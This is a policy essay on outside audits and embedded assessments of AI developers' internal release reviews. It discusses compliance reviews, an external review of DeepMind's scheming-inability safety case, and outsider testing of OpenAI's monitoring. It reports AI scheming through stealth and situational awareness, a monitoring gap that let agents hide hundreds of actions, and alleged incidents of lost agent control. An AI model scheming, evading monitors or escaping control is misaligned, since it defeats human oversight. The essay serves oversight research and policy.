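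Executives at all three companies hold or share the power to release a model, and there is no public record in these cases of an executive who wanted to launch being overruled. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit for a seemingly unilateral decision but argued that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. A hold that management chooses is welcome, but it is weak evidence of whether reviewers could impose one. Kolter's testimony about two requests for delay is still better evidence, though those requests came before any of the holds in the table.

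## Outside checks on internal review

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether its review bodies demanded the 2026 holds or heard about them afterwards. An outside reviewer with access to the company's records could find out. Outside checks could also make bad releases less likely by helping at each of the four steps needed to stop one.

If Kestrel misses its target, outside testers might find a flaw that the staff overlooked. If the testers report to the board, the directors will hear about the flaw even if managers leave it out of their summary. Internal reviewers with doubts would find it easier to object if an independent expert shared those doubts. The chief executive would also think harder about overriding an objection if an outsider was going to publish the override.

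In the earlier example, the four steps had chances of 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and the developer stopped about 17% of bad releases. If outside testers catch half of the problems that staff miss, the first chance rises to 0.85 and the developer stops 20%. If outside checks halve the failures at all four steps, it stops

$$0.85 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.75 \approx 46\%.$$

These numbers are invented, but they show why outside testing has a limited effect if nobody checks what happens to the results.

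### Testing a model, reviewing an argument, auditing a procedure

"Independent assessment" can mean different kinds of work. An outside tester would send Kestrel a fresh set of hacking requests and might find that it refuses 84% of them, not 92%. A reviewer of its safety case would ask whether refusing 90% is enough, and might notice that the argument leaves out attackers who rephrase a request ten times. A compliance reviewer would ask whether the developer followed its own framework, for example whether the review body received the reports before it decided, and who approved the launch.

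Kestrel could pass any one of these checks and fail the others. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compliance from adequacy. Adequacy is whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough for the risk.

Most outside work at AI developers has been model testing. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as model evaluations that check claims about abilities and safeguards, and OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses much the same definition. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) received the finished model, a version with its guardrails removed, the model's unedited reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. This access helps METR judge the model,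 but doesn't let it check whether OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had objected to the release.

### Design choices for a compliance review

Homewood and colleagues set out how a company could arrange a voluntary compliance review, from a cheap version to a thorough one.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | An accounting firm with an AI evaluation firm | An accounting firm with domain experts |
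| Evidence | Public documents, organisation charts | Also internal reports and staff interviews | Also day-to-day operations, monitoring systems and code |
| Publication | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company isn't complying | No delay | Delay certain actions until it complies in a few key areas | Delay certain actions until it complies in key areas |
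| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimalist review would hardly affect a release. An accounting firm could read the framework, confirm that Kestrel's developer has a safety committee, and never learn that the committee hadn't met. Staff interviews make a big difference. Homewood and colleagues cite research finding that employees sometimes tell auditors about problems they haven't told senior management, but warn that staff may censor themselves in front of a reviewer.

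Even in the comprehensive version, the company commissions the review, so it can pick a lenient reviewer. In Gujarat, auditors reported far more honestly once the plants no longer chose or paid them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes standard terms to stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor, waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. AI developers could, for instance, pay into a common fund that assigns the auditors. Several of the paper's co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would get more work if companies adopted the plan, but that is no reason to reject safeguards that would restrict auditors too.

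An annual review also comes too late for most launches. If auditors visit Kestrel's developer each January, they examine a March release ten months after the public got the model. Their findings might improve the review body's next decision, but they can't affect this one. Brundage and colleagues recommend deep periodic audits of slow-changing areas such as governance, plus extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident. Auditors would list the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would expire when any of those assumptions stopped being true.

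Reviewers also have to turn the framework into requirements they can check. They can easily use dated files to check that "the advisory group receives the Safeguards Report before it makes a recommendation." But to check that "safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk," an auditor would have to either accept the company's opinion or go beyond compliance and judge whether the safeguards are adequate.

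### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind argued in a 2025 safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., April 2026) examines that argument and shows how much outsiders can learn from a safety case alone.

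DeepMind argues that, to cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness (an understanding of what it is and of its circumstances). It also argues that tests on stand-in tasks indicate that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or roughly four person-months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft, but the reviewers otherwise had little contact with the company. Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down concerns. They then worked together to check the case's scope and logic, identify ways the model could cause harm, look for counterexamples and build arguments for the opposite conclusion.

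They praised DeepMind for a clear argument and for publishing its tests, but found important gaps:

- DeepMind never defined "severe harm". The reviewers had to choose their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident.
- The case didn't specify whether "the model" included tools, long-term memory or guardrails.
- It covered "internal deployment" without saying who would use the model. That could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom run Search and Android.
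- It didn't say what would make the argument invalid, although developers are actively trying to improve some of the abilities it assumes the model lacks.

The reviewers also challenged the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need the same skill. Barrett and colleagues cited two accidents as counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after faulty software sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes.

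CrowdStrike is the better example, since Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. Neither case shows that someone could cause such a failure on purpose without getting caught. But a misaligned model with permission to release updates might need to get only one bad change accepted, which takes much less stealth than a long campaign of sabotage. If so, a low score on stealth tests isn't enough to show that the model is safe. The safety argument would then depend on the model's situational awareness, and the reviewers found that DeepMind's sources didn't establish the minimum level of awareness needed for severe harm either.

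An internal reviewer could easily have missed some of these gaps. Someone at Google who knows which teams use the model may not notice that the document never names those teams. The premise about oversight is also easier to accept for people who work under it and have seen it succeed.

However, the outsiders couldn't always tell whether something missing from the paper was also missing inside the company. DeepMind may have had a full description of the system that it didn't publish. The outsiders also couldn't establish whether the company had used the safety case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or had written it as research. With access to DeepMind's files and staff, they might have settled both questions quickly.

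### Outsiders inside OpenAI

OpenAI tried this kind of access in the summer of 2026. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test its monitoring system. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They worked under escort, on OpenAI devices that never left the building.

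In three weeks, the two found several weaknesses that OpenAI's own staff had missed, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. This is good evidence that outsiders can help with the first step, finding problems, although OpenAI was still expanding the system during those three weeks.

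OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood published only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact that summary, and the evaluators had no right to disclose the redactions.

METR staff also took part in the separate investigation of the Hugging Face breach, but had little time for it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three investigators spent six days on site over three visits. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

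In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November), OpenAI announced longer arrangements with four organisations. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks from early December.

| | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI chooses which staff it may interview and can withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or feasibility |
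| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one run; the scope of a second assessment, of monitoring, is not yet agreed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

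METR can set its own priorities and design experiments within its one run. Apollo will test four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't elicit it, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it.

The rules on publication are better than in the summer. Under Apollo's terms, as quoted by thezvi, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can say how redactions affected its conclusions. It can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report a refusal to confirm. A company could still hide a detail under these terms, but readers would at least know which parts of the report to be suspicious of.

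In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to list the access it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment. OpenAI also has to approve the people Transluce sends.

Transluce can also take a dispute directly to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive its findings without redactions. This may be the most useful term for internal review, because it gives directors information that management hasn't summarised. The committee would also see findings about internal models that the public can't see.

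thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They are testing models, training and monitoring, so they could miss an override or a skipped step in a release review. Transluce's planned follow-up in early 2027 would come closer by covering how test results influence release decisions, but the details aren't final.

### Altman's pledge and the critics

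On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman matched Anthropic's pledge to bring in independent evaluators with access like an employee's. The November terms provide much less access than that. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. In October, METR had proposed code and infrastructure access comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI admitted in a footnote that it had offered METR a narrower scope than METR proposed.

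Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (republished by Boise State Public Radio) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's Slack messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". Slack messages might be even more useful for a compliance review, since they could show when managers first heard about a problem.

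Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, said that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and wondered why they had to after Altman's public commitment. Both are in a dispute with OpenAI, and the parent organisation of Mother Jones has sued the company. But anyone can check this criticism by comparing the pledge with the published terms.

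OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims in question. Starting small is reasonable with something this new, but the four contracts would be more convincing as a first step if OpenAI set a date for wider access or acknowledged that it hasn't yet kept the September pledge.

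On paper, Anthropic's programme is somewhat closer to its pledge. Hindustan Times reported that the company has agreed to give METR's staff employee-like access, except to model architectures. That exception could matter if a new architecture makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor, because an assessor who can't examine the architecture has to rely on the company's description. METR had already published its disagreement with Anthropic's February risk assessment, so working with the company hasn't stopped METR from criticising it.

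### What laws and the accord require

OpenAI presents its assessments as part of a commitment it made in Washington, according to ITPro. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These are sensible measures, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

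California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is stricter. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the internal governance that ensures staff carry it out and how the company uses third parties to assess risks. The law doesn't require an outside audit, but it does require an anonymous reporting channel for employees who work on severe risks. The company must share these reports with its directors every quarter, leaving out any director a report accuses. An employee's warning about monitoring could therefore reach the board without passing through the executives responsible for a launch.

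| | Publish a framework? | Follow it? | Dates | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Not a legal duty | Not a legal duty | Signed 29 September 2026 | None |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Yes | In force since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Yes | In force from 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU code of practice | Signatories give it to the AI Office | Signatories commit to it | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | For breaking the AI Act: 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

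A legal duty to follow a framework requires only what the framework says, so if the framework lets the chief executive reject the reviewers' advice, doing so complies with the law. The duty also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because a promise to act "as appropriate" is hard to break. For OpenAI, the duty applies to the Frontier Governance Framework, so breaking the Preparedness Framework isn't automatically a violation, although a misleading public statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk could be.

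New York's RAISE Act resembles California's law but requires companies to report serious incidents faster, within 72 hours. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the act's starting date. Illinois lawmakers also passed a frontier AI bill, SB 315, which was awaiting the governor's signature in May 2026, according to CIO Dive.

The EU code has the most detailed requirements for how a company organises its review. Signatories, including OpenAI, agree to make specific people responsible for overseeing and managing severe risks. They also agree to have someone inside or outside the company check for the board that the process works, a task close to internal audit. At least once a year, they must assess whether they followed their framework and whether it is still adequate. The code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding, and a company with a turnover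 of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, enough to outweigh the cost of many delays.

### What a government can force a company to reveal

An attorney general can demand documents that an invited assessor can only request. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced that Bonta had served such a demand on OpenAI on 30 September. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state's November complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

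If that is right, about two thirds of the incidents were missing from the public record. Some may have been too minor to publish. It would be more serious if OpenAI's board had also heard of only 27, which an auditor could check in the committee's papers.

The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be much higher if the court counted misled customers instead. The orders the state wants could matter more than the penalties. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up the profits from them. Courts are slow, so even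 a victory for the state would come long after the decisions it concerns.

### Dependence, leaks and paperwork

Assessors who rely on a company's goodwill have a reason to be gentle, because an organisation that publishes a harsh report may not get access to the next model. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post about GPT-5.6 Sol, though that doesn't mean METR softened anything. A legal right of access would address this problem most directly. Until there is one, assessors can publish what they asked for and didn't get, as Transluce did. Brundage and colleagues also propose a body to oversee the auditors themselves. It would be modelled on the one that supervises the auditors of US public companies, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

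AI companies have reason to worry that evaluators could take secrets to rivals. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That is about 12 a year across all kinds of third party, so it is weak evidence of how often a carefully supervised reviewer leaks. The escorts and company devices used in the summer pilot seem adequate precautions when reviewers read code or sensitive transcripts. A company can also log which files a reviewer opens. The risk of leaks is a weaker reason to restrict interviews, because a reviewer under a confidentiality agreement can hear about a missed test without learning how to build the model.

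Audits that reward paperwork may be the most serious danger, since they could make outsiders more confident without making anyone safer. Suppose half of all developers have an effective review. A paper audit passes 95% of these and 80% of the others, so a pass raises the chance that a developer's review is effective from 50% to only

$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.80} \approx 54\%.$$

Suppose half of internal reviews are good. If a deeper audit passes 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad, a review that passes has a 75% chance of being good. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors state how much assurance they offer on a four-level scale. They place the best current practice at the first level and think the leading companies should soon reach the second, where auditors rely less on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level,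 and nobody yet knows how to do that.

An auditor could go beyond paperwork by tracing one release from start to finish. For Kestrel, the auditor would start with the raw test results, check which of them appeared in the report, read the reviewers' objections, and compare the date of their recommendation with the date the developer announced the launch. The auditor would also interview the testers without their managers present. The auditor should choose the release, because the company would probably offer its tidiest one.
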